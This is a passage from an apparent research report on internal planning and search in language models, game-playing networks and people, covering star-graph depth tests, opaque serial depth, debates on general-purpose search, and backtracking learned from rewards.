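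Stronger evidence comes from networks trained to play games, which are not language models. A game has known states, actions and outcomes, so researchers can look for a specific future move in the activations and check whether it affects the present one. Jenner and colleagues did this in the Leela chess network for a move two plies ahead, and Cruz's later work suggests that the network considers more than one line of play.

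Two studies examined networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and a careless push can make the level impossible. In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network sometimes paced back and forth in difficult positions, which gave it extra computation before it pushed a box. They trained probes to predict the network's future actions, then used the probes to change its activations and control its actions. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network of the same kind and found activations that, as Nainani and colleagues put it, encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. Bush and colleagues tracked how these plans developed over successive steps of computation, and found that altering them changed the network's behavior. They concluded that the network's procedure resembles a search that works forwards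 from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

The Sokoban work comes closer to the stricter standard because it identifies a whole sequence of actions, tracks how the networks build it, and shows that it affects their behavior. But the claim that this process resembles a particular search algorithm rests on a qualitative analysis of the plans. The networks can also run several steps of computation before each move and were trained only on one puzzle, so a language model may not have learned anything similar.

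None of the language-model studies described here shows a model working out the consequences of several plans and comparing them to choose one. Most of the studies were not designed to test for this, and their negative results come from particular tasks and fairly small models.

None of these studies compared a model's internal planning with data from people doing the same task. Maar and colleagues mention research on how people plan their words before speaking, but only as background. Measuring when people writing a couplet settle on the rhyme would provide a human comparison for the findings about line breaks.

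The nearest thing to a comparison with human procedure concerns addition. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku works out 36 + 59 along parallel paths, one of which estimates the total while another finds the last digit. Like many people, it has memorised the sums of single digits, but the rest of its method differs from the one taught in school. Asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method instead, saying it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do addition through a different process.

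## How far ahead can models plan without writing?

Researchers have found only short plans in language models' activations, such as a rhyme planned about eight tokens ahead. To find out how far ahead a model can plan without writing, researchers can give it a problem that requires several steps of look-ahead, let it write only the answer, and add steps until it fails.

### Why an unwritten search is limited

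A language model computes each token with a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from lower layers, at the current token and at earlier ones, but not from the layers above it. A result from a later layer can reach the first layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next pass. A model that writes out its search can therefore use each step to work out the next, as long as it has room for more tokens, while a model that answers immediately has to fit the whole search into one pass.

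*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out between one piece of readable text and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper calculates upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Each operation is very small, such as adding two numbers, so a single step of a plan may take many of them.

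Using a slightly different definition, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the number of activations each layer passes on at each token, and $S$ is the text length in tokens. With 60 layers, $d=4{,}096$ and $S=131{,}072$, the depth is $60\times(48+17+17)=4{,}920$. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the text length adds only 60. Written reasoning does not increase the depth, because the count restarts at every written token.

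Sheffield and colleagues find that this depth has grown slowly in open models and that no open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 on a similar measure.

Other designs could raise the limit much faster. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to feed their own activations back in for several rounds before choosing the next token. These models did substantially better than ordinary ones on mazes and Sudoku. With 100 rounds, the depth of 4,920 in the example would become 492,000.

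These numbers don't measure how many steps of a *plan* fit into one pass, because a layer can cover more than one step. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that someone could build a transformer with $k$ layers that looks $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, which is 33 steps for eight layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can tell which points are connected in networks up to $3^L$ steps across. So even a small network could in principle look far ahead, though training may never produce one that does.

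### The star-graph task

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this in *The Depth Ceiling* with *star graphs*. A star graph has a centre with several branches of equal length, and the target is the end of one branch. The model reads the centre, the target and a shuffled list of connections, and has to name the first point on the branch to the target.

Here is an example with three branches of four steps. The centre is 7 and the target is 8:

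- 7 – 2 – 9 – 4 – 11
- 7 – 5 – 12 – 1 – 8
- 7 – 10 – 3 – 6 – 13

The right answer is 5. The model sees only the twelve connections in random order ("9 4, 7 5, 3 6, 1 8" and so on), and the numbering changes with each problem. Points 2, 5 and 10 look alike from the centre, so the model can't tell which is right from the first step alone.

During training, the model gets only the correct first point. Each model also trains at a single depth, so it can't learn three-step problems first and build up to four. A search that gets halfway doesn't help, because the model still has to guess.

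Guessing is right half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten, so Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of branches. The score is 1 for perfect play and 0 for guessing. They tested 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches at each depth, and counted a model as succeeding at that depth if it beat chance for at least one of these branch counts, at a strict significance threshold of $10^{-5}$.

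This tests for *any* sign of planning at a given depth. With ten branches and 100 test problems, 26 correct answers are enough to pass.

### Four ways to solve it

Xu and colleagues describe two general strategies, working forward from the centre and working backward from the target.

A model searching forward could follow all the branches at once. In the example, it would hold points 2, 5 and 10, then 9, 12 and 3, then 4, 1 and 6, and finally 11, 8 and 13. It would track three positions for four rounds and store the first step that led to each. If it followed one branch at a time, it could need 12 steps, or 8 if it worked out the last branch by elimination.

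Searching backward is easier. The target connects only to 1, which leads to 12, then 5, then the centre. That takes four steps, however many branches there are.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues found that transformers trained on a suitable mix of problems use a different strategy. For each point, the models store the set of points reachable from it, and then merge these sets. If each set covers every point within two steps, one merge extends that to four.

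| Strategy | Rounds in the example | Rounds for 3 branches of 20 steps | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, all branches at once | 4 | 20 | 3 positions |
| Forward, one branch at a time | up to 12 | up to 60 | 1 position |
| Backward from the target | 4 | 20 | 1 position |
| Merging paths | 2 | 5 | A set for every point |

Only the forward strategies resemble the search that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to people playing four-in-a-row, and even they don't need heuristic values. A model that traces back from the target carries out several dependent steps, but it never considers an alternative, evaluates a state or prunes a branch, so this report defines its method as a shortcut rather than plan search. A high score on star graphs therefore shows that a model can carry out a chain of unwritten steps, which a search would need, but it doesn't show that the model searches.

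The design also avoids two other shortcuts. At a depth of two, the answer is the point next to the target, so Xu and colleagues left that depth out. They also asked for only the first point, because every later point on a branch follows from the one before. In earlier studies, models learned to write the whole path. They saw the correct earlier points during training, so they could get most of the path right by copying the next connection, without learning to choose the branch. Researchers call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.

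### How deep the models got

Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch, with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and four of Alibaba's open Qwen models. Outsiders can't fine-tune GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, so the researchers put three solved examples in the prompt and tested it with reasoning switched off.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth above chance |
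|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 training problems | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 training problems | 3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10,000 training problems | 4 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 training problems | 4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2,000 training problems | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 training problems | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models were much better at handling many branches. With ten branches, the small transformer failed even at a depth of three, and didn't learn to name a point next to the centre. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved those problems perfectly, but failed at a depth of four regardless of the number of branches. Fine-tuned GPT-4o could handle ten branches of five steps (51 points) but not two branches of six steps (13 points), so the size of the graph was evidently not the obstacle.

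Xu and colleagues conclude that scale does little for depth. Their count of depths hides a large improvement in reliability, though. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had an average skill of 0.44 at a depth of four and 0.07 at five. GPT-5.4 had 0.99 and 0.82, and still 0.63 at six. (The two models may also differ in ways other than scale.)

The threshold can also understate how far ahead a model can plan. Without examples, GPT-5.4's official depth is five. At a depth of six with ten branches, its score corresponds to 25 right answers, one short of the threshold. Across all five branch counts at that depth, its scores correspond to about 207 right answers out of 500, compared with about 138 expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 therefore probably had some ability at six steps without examples. With examples, its official depth is seven, but that doesn't mean it solves seven-step problems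 reliably.

### Learning a strategy and carrying it out

How far ahead models can plan is limited mostly by what they *learn* from final answers. When Xu and colleagues trained models on six-step problems, none did better than chance. But models trained on five-step problems learned a strategy that beat chance on problems of up to eight steps. Giving the small transformer 32 layers instead of eight didn't help it learn four-step problems, which fits the proofs that eight layers are enough to look much further ahead.

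The researchers also trained models to write out the path back from the target before answering. All the Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and solved 20-step problems almost perfectly. The researchers then gradually deleted the written steps during further training, after which the small transformer could solve six-step problems without writing, though only with two branches.

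How far a model can look ahead also depends on the problems it trains on. According to Xu and colleagues, Saparov and colleagues trained transformers on shallow and deep problems together, and these models could look ahead at least 15 steps in one pass with near-perfect accuracy. The models still struggled on larger graphs, even when allowed to write intermediate steps, so writing doesn't solve every search problem as easily as it solves star graphs.

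The training objective also affects how far ahead a model can plan. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on star graphs with two paths of five points. Counting the centre as one of the five, each path has four steps, the same depth at which the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* failed. Training the model to predict only the next token left accuracy at 50%, no better than guessing. Training it to predict the next two tokens raised accuracy to 100%, even though it still wrote one token at a time when tested. DeepSeek-V3 and other leading models use objectives of this kind, so a ceiling found with ordinary training may not apply to them.

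Luck also seems to have affected the results. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters learned five-step problems with four or five branches but not with two, three or ten. GPT-4o learned them with every number of branches except four. A firm limit on depth should not vary so irregularly with the number of branches. Repeating the training from different random starting points would show how much of the variation is chance. GPT-4o also had only 100 training problems. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise its ceiling, but they think this is unlikely because models go so abruptly from perfect scores to guessing.

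### Which strategy did they use?

To find out how the small transformer solved the task, Xu and colleagues measured its attention, the weight it gives each part of the input. They calculated how much of its attention to the connections went to those on the target's branch. With $k$ branches, a model that attends to all connections equally would have a share of $1/k$, or about 33% for three branches.

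The share was almost exactly $1/k$ when the transformer failed, and much higher when it succeeded with three or more branches. With four and five branches, the lower layers attended to the target and the higher layers followed the connections back towards the centre, as expected of a backward search. Huang, Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in the transformers they trained to predict two tokens.

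With two branches, the share was about half whether the transformer succeeded or failed. Xu and colleagues suggest that it followed one branch forward and chose the other if the first didn't reach the target. The measure can't confirm this, since uniform attention would also give a share of about half.

Attention shows where a model gets information but not what it does with it. The researchers measured attention only from the last token of the input, so they could have missed work the model did at earlier tokens, such as merging paths. Patching the activations for one connection on the path, as in the studies of rhyme, would test whether the answer depends on that connection.

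The fine-tuned models' mistakes provide separate evidence. On problems deeper than those they had trained on, they often named a point on the right branch but too far from the centre. In the example, this would be answering 12 instead of 5. A model that traces back from 8 would make this mistake if it stopped one step early, whereas a model that searches forward has already passed 5 and has no obvious reason to answer 12. These mistakes made up 95% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's errors. They were less common in more capable models, which Xu and colleagues suggest may combine several strategies.

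### Two planning abilities

A star graph tests one narrow skill, and a model may be good at some parts of planning and bad at others. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for separate abilities in the answers of 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,040 questions of eight types, such as which actions are possible now, what an action would change, or which facts could ever become true. They answered directly, after written reasoning, or with a scratchpad of files listing states still to explore, states already visited and dead ends.

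The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. They compared models with one to four abilities. In their preferred version, a question requires two abilities at once:

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2-b_2),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each $\theta$ is the model's level of an ability, and each $b$ is the level the question requires. If a model is 2 above the required level in the first ability and 2 below it in the second, its chance of a right answer is $0.88\times0.12$, or about 10%. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, the two differences would cancel out and the chance would be 50%.

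This version best balanced fit and simplicity, though it predicted only slightly more held-out answers correctly than the version that assumes a single ability (86.1% compared with 84.7%).

Huang, Zhang and colleagues call the first ability *operational reasoning*, which covers what an action requires and what it changes. The second is *structural enumeration*, which covers what is reachable at all and what every successful plan must pass through. Larger models were much better at the first but hardly better at the second:

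| Estimated effect on ability | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Written reasoning, compared with direct answers | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad, compared with direct answers | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Writing doesn't automatically give a model a better search, even when it has to keep the files a search program would keep. To find out why, the researchers gave one 27-billion-parameter model a complete, verified list of what was reachable. On questions about which facts could become true, its accuracy rose from 56.9% with written reasoning alone to 70.0% with the list. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly or explored it incorrectly. But the verified list did not help with questions about what every plan must pass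 through (53.8% without it and 52.3% with it), so the lack of a list can't explain the whole weakness.

This study makes different demands from the star-graph study, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with the finding that scale helps with breadth in star graphs. For a model that traces back from the target in a star graph, extra branches are only distractions, and a larger model may be better at ignoring them. A question about everything that could ever happen requires the model to examine the alternatives. This study doesn't measure how many unwritten steps a model can take, and its largest models are much smaller than today's frontier systems.

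### Comparing with people

GPT-5.4's depth of seven is larger than the 4 to 6 plies that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated for people playing four-in-a-row, but the comparison means little. Each ply in that game is a choice among many moves, and looking ahead helps only if the player can judge the resulting position, whereas a step in a star graph follows a connection already in the list.

In *Think Fast* (2026), Gould and colleagues estimate time horizons for frontier models that answer without written reasoning. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. It can't be converted into a number of steps ahead, because tasks that take people equally long can differ in how many steps must be done in sequence. Suppose one task consists of 60 separate sums and another of 60 sums in which each needs the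 result of the one before. If a sum takes ten seconds, both tasks take a person ten minutes, but a model might do the separate sums in parallel in a single pass and be unable to finish the chain.

For a fair comparison, researchers would give people the same graphs that models get, written as shuffled lists of numbered connections, because a drawing would let people follow the branch with their eyes. Participants would name only the first point, without taking notes or talking, and researchers would score them with the same skill formula and threshold. One group would train on a single depth with feedback only on the final answer, to test whether people discover a strategy when models don't. Another group would learn the backward strategy first, to test how far people can carry it out.

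Time is harder to match, because a person has no equivalent of a single pass through the layers. Someone who looks at the list for a minute can take one step, remember the result and look again, which is closer to what a model does when it writes. Researchers could vary the time limit and report how planning depth changes, instead of treating one limit as equivalent to a single pass.

Eye movements and errors would help show whether a person works backward or forward. Someone working backward should look first for the target, and someone working forward should start with the centre. If time ran out, a person working backward might name a point further along the correct branch, as the fine-tuned models did. Response times would also help if researchers padded every list to the same length with unrelated connections.

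Testing for plan search itself would also require a different graph. If paths branched into dead ends both from the start and back from the target, neither people nor models could reach the answer by following a single line. If each complete route also had a different total weight, they would have to compare routes.

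## Where would human-like search come from?

If a model passed such a test by comparing whole routes to about the same depth as people and dropping the same kinds of branches, it might have learned this from human text, or similar pressures might have shaped both it and people. But models and people may not search in closely similar ways, because they differ in memory, in the effort or computation each step of thinking takes, and in the rewards that shape their behavior.

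### What human text passes on

When people write down a plan, they usually record only the result. A recipe or a list of chess moves doesn't show what its author considered and rejected. Some text does show this process, such as an annotated chess game or a forum thread in which someone debugs a program. A model trained to predict both kinds of text could learn how people talk about planning, which plans they choose, or how they arrive at those plans.

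A language model can learn how people describe a procedure, or what results it gives, without learning the procedure itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to explain addition the way schools teach it, but it adds by another method. The searchless chess network learned to approximate Stockfish's scores without running Stockfish's search. Schultz and colleagues taught a language model a search procedure from text, but that text contained written-out search trees, which people rarely produce.

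The clearest sign of imitation would be a shared habit that doesn't help, since a model could develop a helpful one without imitating people. In the six-box task, people stopped exploring a plan when they reached a large loss, even when stopping cost them money. If a language model did the same, human text would be a plausible source of the habit.

This habit may be hard to pass on through text, though, because people probably prune without noticing and so don't write about it. A model trained on finished plans might instead learn that people seldom choose ones that begin with a loss. It would then avoid the same plans that people do, but without pruning anything.

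### Same problem, different constraints

Any capable planner needs a way to ignore most possible plans. If that need is strong enough, systems trained without human data should also use heuristic values, prune plans, and stop searching early.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, was an early example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its neural network directed the search towards promising lines. The paper calls this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search", though AlphaZero still examined far more positions than a person does. Programmers also supplied the tree search, so AlphaZero learned only which lines to examine.

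Models and people search under different constraints, which could lead to different algorithms. A transformer can process every connection in a list at once, but it can take only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to write something down. A person can keep taking steps for minutes but can hold only a few things in mind, so the path-merging method that some transformers learned would overwhelm a person's memory. A model can also return to a half-explored branch more easily than a person can, because its written trace doesn't fade. Incentives differ too, since R1-Zero lost no reward for a long search, while a person has to spend time and effort on one.

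| What researchers could examine | If models imitate people | If shared pressures dominate | If different constraints dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human habits that lower the score | Some appear in models, if text conveys them | They don't appear | They don't appear |
| A system that has never seen human data | Less human-like | Still human-like | Not human-like |
| The same model with a different memory limit or cost per step | Little change | Little change, because the problem is the same | A large change |

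The last two columns both assume that a system adapts to its circumstances, but they differ over whether the circumstances of people and models are similar enough. The first row needs care because a habit that loses points in one experiment may be useful elsewhere. Giving up on plans that begin with a disaster probably avoids a lot of wasted thought in everyday life, so a system trained on varied problems might acquire that habit independently.

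### The case for general-purpose search

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the best-known argument for convergence in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). He argues that training should tend to produce a process that takes any problem from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it.

His first premise is that people have such a process. The same person can find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate an online debate. People usually plan by using constraints that each rule out many plans at once, rather than by generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. To plan a trip to the grocery store, for example, someone with a full calendar first looks for a free slot, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, and leaves the exact route for later.

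He then argues that search is recursive. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is a smaller problem of the same kind. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can solve both, so being *retargetable* is useful even to a system that only ever has one overall goal.

One difficulty is that efficient search needs heuristics, and these seem specialised. Straight-line distance helps in planning a drive but not in moderating a debate. Wentworth answers that there are general ways to produce heuristics, such as *relaxation*, in which the planner ignores some constraints, solves the easier problem and uses the solution as a guide. In a maze, for instance, the shortest path ignoring the walls is a straight line, and its length is a useful heuristic for the real maze. He adds that heuristics tend to depend more on the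 environment than on the goal. For example, a person who is short of time can start with the calendar when planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout.

The remaining premises are about training. Wentworth claims that training favors compact solutions, because a solution that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary and so takes up more of the space of possible networks. As an invented example, suppose each parameter a solution uses must fall within a particular tenth of its range. A solution that uses three parameters then occupies $0.1^3$, or a thousandth, of the space, while one that uses six occupies a millionth, so training is more likely to find the three-parameter solution. If the network also has to handle varied problems, the most compact solution may be a single search procedure with a few general heuristics.

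Thane Ruthenis replied that novelty creates a more direct pressure toward search, and Wentworth agreed. A system that keeps facing problems unlike any it has seen cannot rely on memorized answers, however compactly it stores them.

Even if all of these premises hold, the conclusion also covers methods that aren't plan search in the sense used here. Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, objected that Wentworth's definition seems to include fitting a line to data with a matrix formula, which gives the answer without weighing any alternatives. A model that traces back from the target of a star graph would also qualify, because it accepts a goal and returns a plan. The argument also doesn't predict a particular depth, breadth or pruning rule, so two systems could both fit its conclusion and search very differently.

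### The case for a bundle of heuristics

Shortly before Wentworth's essay, Ivan Vendrov argued nearly the opposite in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. Gradient descent is the method that adjusts a network's weights during training. Vendrov's main point is that a search procedure may be short to describe but require a lot of computation to run, and a modern network has a fixed amount for each pass.

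Suppose a network has 100 units of computation, and a rough evaluation of one state takes 10. It can roughly evaluate ten future states, or use all 100 units to evaluate the current one. Training will favor whichever gives better results on the problem. In many cases that could be a large collection of specialized heuristics with no search.

Vendrov also rejects the premise about compactness. Developers commonly train networks with weight decay, which favours small weights, but small weights don't necessarily make a short description. Say two inputs always have the same value $x$, and the network has to output $4x$. It could use weights of 4 and 0, or 2 and 2. The first solution needs only one connection, but weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 16 for the first and 8 for the second, so it favours the one that uses both connections.

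He adds that if trained networks left most of their parameters free, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but he says performance drops dramatically after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq answered that even half of the possible directions being free would be a lot, and that free directions may not correspond to individual parameters that someone could delete. The argument depends on whether a search procedure takes up less of a network than the heuristics it would replace, and neither side had measured this.

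Vendrov partly changed his mind. He considered general ways of producing heuristics a strong reason to expect something like A* search inside trained networks. But he thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, and not to ordinary transformers.

Later evidence partly supports Wentworth. The Sokoban networks do reuse their layers before each move, and they learned to plan in a way that resembles search from rewards, without human examples. Leela's chess network looks ahead without reusing its layers, but it was trained to predict the choices of a tree search in games it played against itself, so its training directly favored approximating a search. Both cases show that look-ahead can arise without human text. But each network plays only one game, so neither shows the general-purpose search he expects.

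Vendrov's objections are weaker for written search than for search inside a single pass, because a model that writes a reasoning trace and rereads its intermediate results is running a kind of loop. Models may also combine search with heuristics, looking a few steps ahead in some situations and relying on learned responses in the rest, much as people appear to do.

### Did people learn to plan from culture?

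Wentworth takes human planning to be a general ability. Another view is that people mostly copy their planning from others. On this view, a student nearing the end of school looks at colleges because that is the normal thing to do, not because they worked backwards from a distant goal. Someone who orders a cake a week before they need it may have picked up the habit of ordering food in advance.

One argument for this view is that long-range planning would be very hard to learn by trial and error. When a reward arrives weeks or years after an action, it is hard to tell which action led to it. Culture avoids this problem because people copy the habits of those who succeeded, and useful habits spread even if nobody knows why they work.

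If this is right, text should be a good source of human-like planning, since writing is one of the ways people pass these habits to one another. No deeper procedure would exist for a model to reconstruct from its results. Inheritance and convergence would also be less distinct, because people and models would both have inherited their planning from the same culture.

The evidence for this view is largely introspective and concerns decisions about life and work. The view fits laboratory tasks less well. In Mouselab, people change which rewards they look up depending on the problem, and they can judge a new board game from its rules by imagining a few rounds of play. Nobody taught them to do this for those tasks. Culture may supply many of the options and subgoals that people consider, such as applying to college or drawing up a budget, while individuals simulate the next few steps. If so,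 models could inherit the options from text without inheriting the simulation.

### Some base models already backtrack

The most direct evidence that training text matters comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two open base models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way with rewards on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30-25+3)\times4$. Both models did badly at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen's accuracy was about 60% and Llama's about 30%.

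The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to look for four behaviors in the models' text: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any reward training, Qwen showed all four considerably more often than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generally showed more of them than the small one but still rarely backtracked, so size alone doesn't produce backtracking.

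This matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time. Each model made four attempts at every problem. If a model backtracks in one attempt out of 1,000, the chance that at least one of the four includes backtracking is 0.4%. If it backtracks in one out of ten, the chance is 34%, which gives training much more backtracking to reinforce.

To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues first trained the models on examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular behaviors. When the examples included backtracking, Llama then improved as much from rewards as Qwen had. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at about 30–35%, so length alone was not enough. Examples with the right behaviors but wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones, so Llama's gain came from seeing the behaviors and did not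 depend on correct answers.

When the examples had shown all four behaviors, training with rewards then strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and working backwards. Each of these two survived when the examples had paired it with backtracking alone. Qwen's writing also changed. At first it wrote judgments like "8\*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it often just tried one combination after another until it found a solution. Its trace became less like a person thinking aloud, though it still recorded a search.

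Gandhi and colleagues also measured how often the behaviors occur in a sample of 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections. Backtracking and verification were infrequent, as one would expect if writers mostly publish finished solutions. The researchers then built two sets of 8.3 million tokens from one of the collections, one rich in the four behaviors and the other with very little of them. Llama improved as much as Qwen from training with rewards if it had first been trained on the rich set, but only a little if it had first been trained on the other.

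This comes close to an experiment on inheritance, because the model, the rewards and the amount of mathematics were the same and only the behaviors in the text differed. But the text wasn't purely human, since a larger Qwen model had selected the documents and rewritten each one as a question, a train of thought and an answer. The rewriting was meant to preserve the original behaviors, but it may have made the backtracking clearer or more regular. It is also unclear where Qwen's own behaviors came from. Alibaba hasn't released the model's training data, which could include text by other models as well as by people.

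The study also can't show that the resulting search was human-like. Any Countdown player, human or model, has to give up on combinations that don't work, and Gandhi and colleagues did not compare the models' attempts with those of human players. They did find that a modest amount of text can determine whether training with rewards develops backtracking at all.

### Learning to backtrack from rewards

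*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that, in a very simple setting, rewards can teach a model to backtrack even when none of its training examples show backtracking. RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example solutions.

The model moves through a map in which a starting point leads to a fork with $W$ branches, each ending in a leaf. One leaf is the target. Each branch contains $K$ "diamonds", which are pairs of points joined by $L$ parallel connections. The model chooses its next connection using only the one it just took and the direction it was travelling, so its choices don't depend on its earlier path or on which leaf is the target. After pretraining, it has learned the map and picks each available connection with equal probability, including the one it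 just took.

Wei and Kim first train this model on the shortest paths from the start to the leaves. These paths only ever go forward, so the model learns to keep going forward, but its choices when it is facing backward never change. That becomes a problem when it reaches the wrong leaf. At each diamond on the way back, it has to cross the diamond, with probability $L/(L+1)$, and then take the one connection that leads further back instead of one of the $L$ that return, with probability $1/(L+1)$. If it turns around at any point, it runs all the way to the leaf again. The chance that it gets out of the branch in one go is

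$$\left(\frac{L}{(L+1)^2}\right)^{K}.$$

With $L=5$, this is 5/36 for one diamond, about 1 in 370 for three, and about 1 in 7 trillion for 15. According to Wei and Kim, the model's expected total time grows in proportion to $W L^K$.

With reward training, the model starts from the same pretrained state but learns from its own attempts. An attempt $y$ at reaching target $x$ earns

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{y\text{ reaches }x\}-\beta\,|y|,$$

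where $|y|$ is the number of steps and $\beta$ is the penalty for each one. Wandering around in a wrong branch now lowers the reward, so training affects the backward choices too.

At first, training may push some of these choices the wrong way. A model facing backward in the middle of a branch may be returning from a wrong leaf, or it may have turned around by accident on the right branch. As the model gets better at going forward, such accidents become rare and training corrects the backward choices. In the end, the model follows each branch to its leaf and comes straight back. Its expected time is then proportional to $WK$, and in a simulation with 15 branches of 15 diamonds, it averaged about 900 steps.

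So a learner can acquire efficient backtracking from rewards without seeing an example of it, which supports convergence. But the two kinds of training give different results mainly because the examples leave out dead ends. Wei and Kim also prove that a fresh model can learn to backtrack just as efficiently by copying the reward-trained model's traces, dead ends included. The theorem is therefore about learning from flawless solutions. Human text mostly presents solutions that way, but some of it includes backtracking, and Gandhi and colleagues found that a small amount of text with backtracking made a large difference.

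The other assumptions limit the result further. Training and testing use the same map, so the proof doesn't cover new problems. This can matter a lot, since the performance of the maze transformer that copied A* traces collapsed on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. The proof also assumes that pretraining has taught the model the map almost perfectly, and that training is a smooth process without the noise that comes from a limited number of attempts. The step penalty matters too, because without it or some limit on length, a model that wandered would eventually reach the target and earn the same reward as an efficient one.

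The learned behavior is also very simple. The model keeps going in whichever direction it is facing, and when it gets back to the fork, it picks a branch at random, possibly the one it just left. It has learned from rewards to backtrack, but it never estimates how good a state is or compares two plans, so it has not learned plan search.

### A player that never saw a human game

AlphaZero can be used to look for convergence in four-in-a-row, the game with the most detailed human data. In *Limitations in planning abilities in AlphaZero*, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) studied a version that had learned the game through self-play. Its training included no human games, so any resemblance to people in what it learned can't come from imitation.

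AlphaZero and the program that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to human players both estimate the value of a position and search a tree selectively. People wrote both search procedures, so we can infer little about learning from this similarity. AlphaZero's value estimates are more informative because it had to learn them. Lin and colleagues report that AlphaZero played strongly but had not learned some of the features that people use to judge a board, and that it failed 45% of the puzzles they gave it. A later abstract of the work, *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, reports a 93% failure rate.

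The figures differ so much between versions that neither is strong evidence. The result may depend on which puzzles the researchers chose or how they trained the network. A strong player might also do badly on puzzles because their positions seldom come up when it plays itself. Without people's scores on the same puzzles, the failure rate doesn't show that people would do better.

The later version also reports that adding a value function based on human play improved AlphaZero's puzzle accuracy by 15%. Accuracy rose from 7% to 22% if this means percentage points, or to only about 8% if it means a relative improvement. Either way, AlphaZero benefited from knowledge it hadn't learned through self-play. This is some evidence for divergence, because playing the same game with the same goal of winning did not lead AlphaZero to the values people use.

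The opposite comparison would be a transformer that learns four-in-a-row only by predicting people's moves, with no reward for winning. Predicting those moves well wouldn't show that it searches as people do, just as Centaur's fit to human choices didn't show which algorithm it uses. If people often overlook diagonal threats, for example, the transformer could learn to predict those mistakes without considering any future positions. Its training data also wouldn't include anyone's reasoning, so it could inherit human search only by reconstructing it from the moves.

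### Text and rewards together

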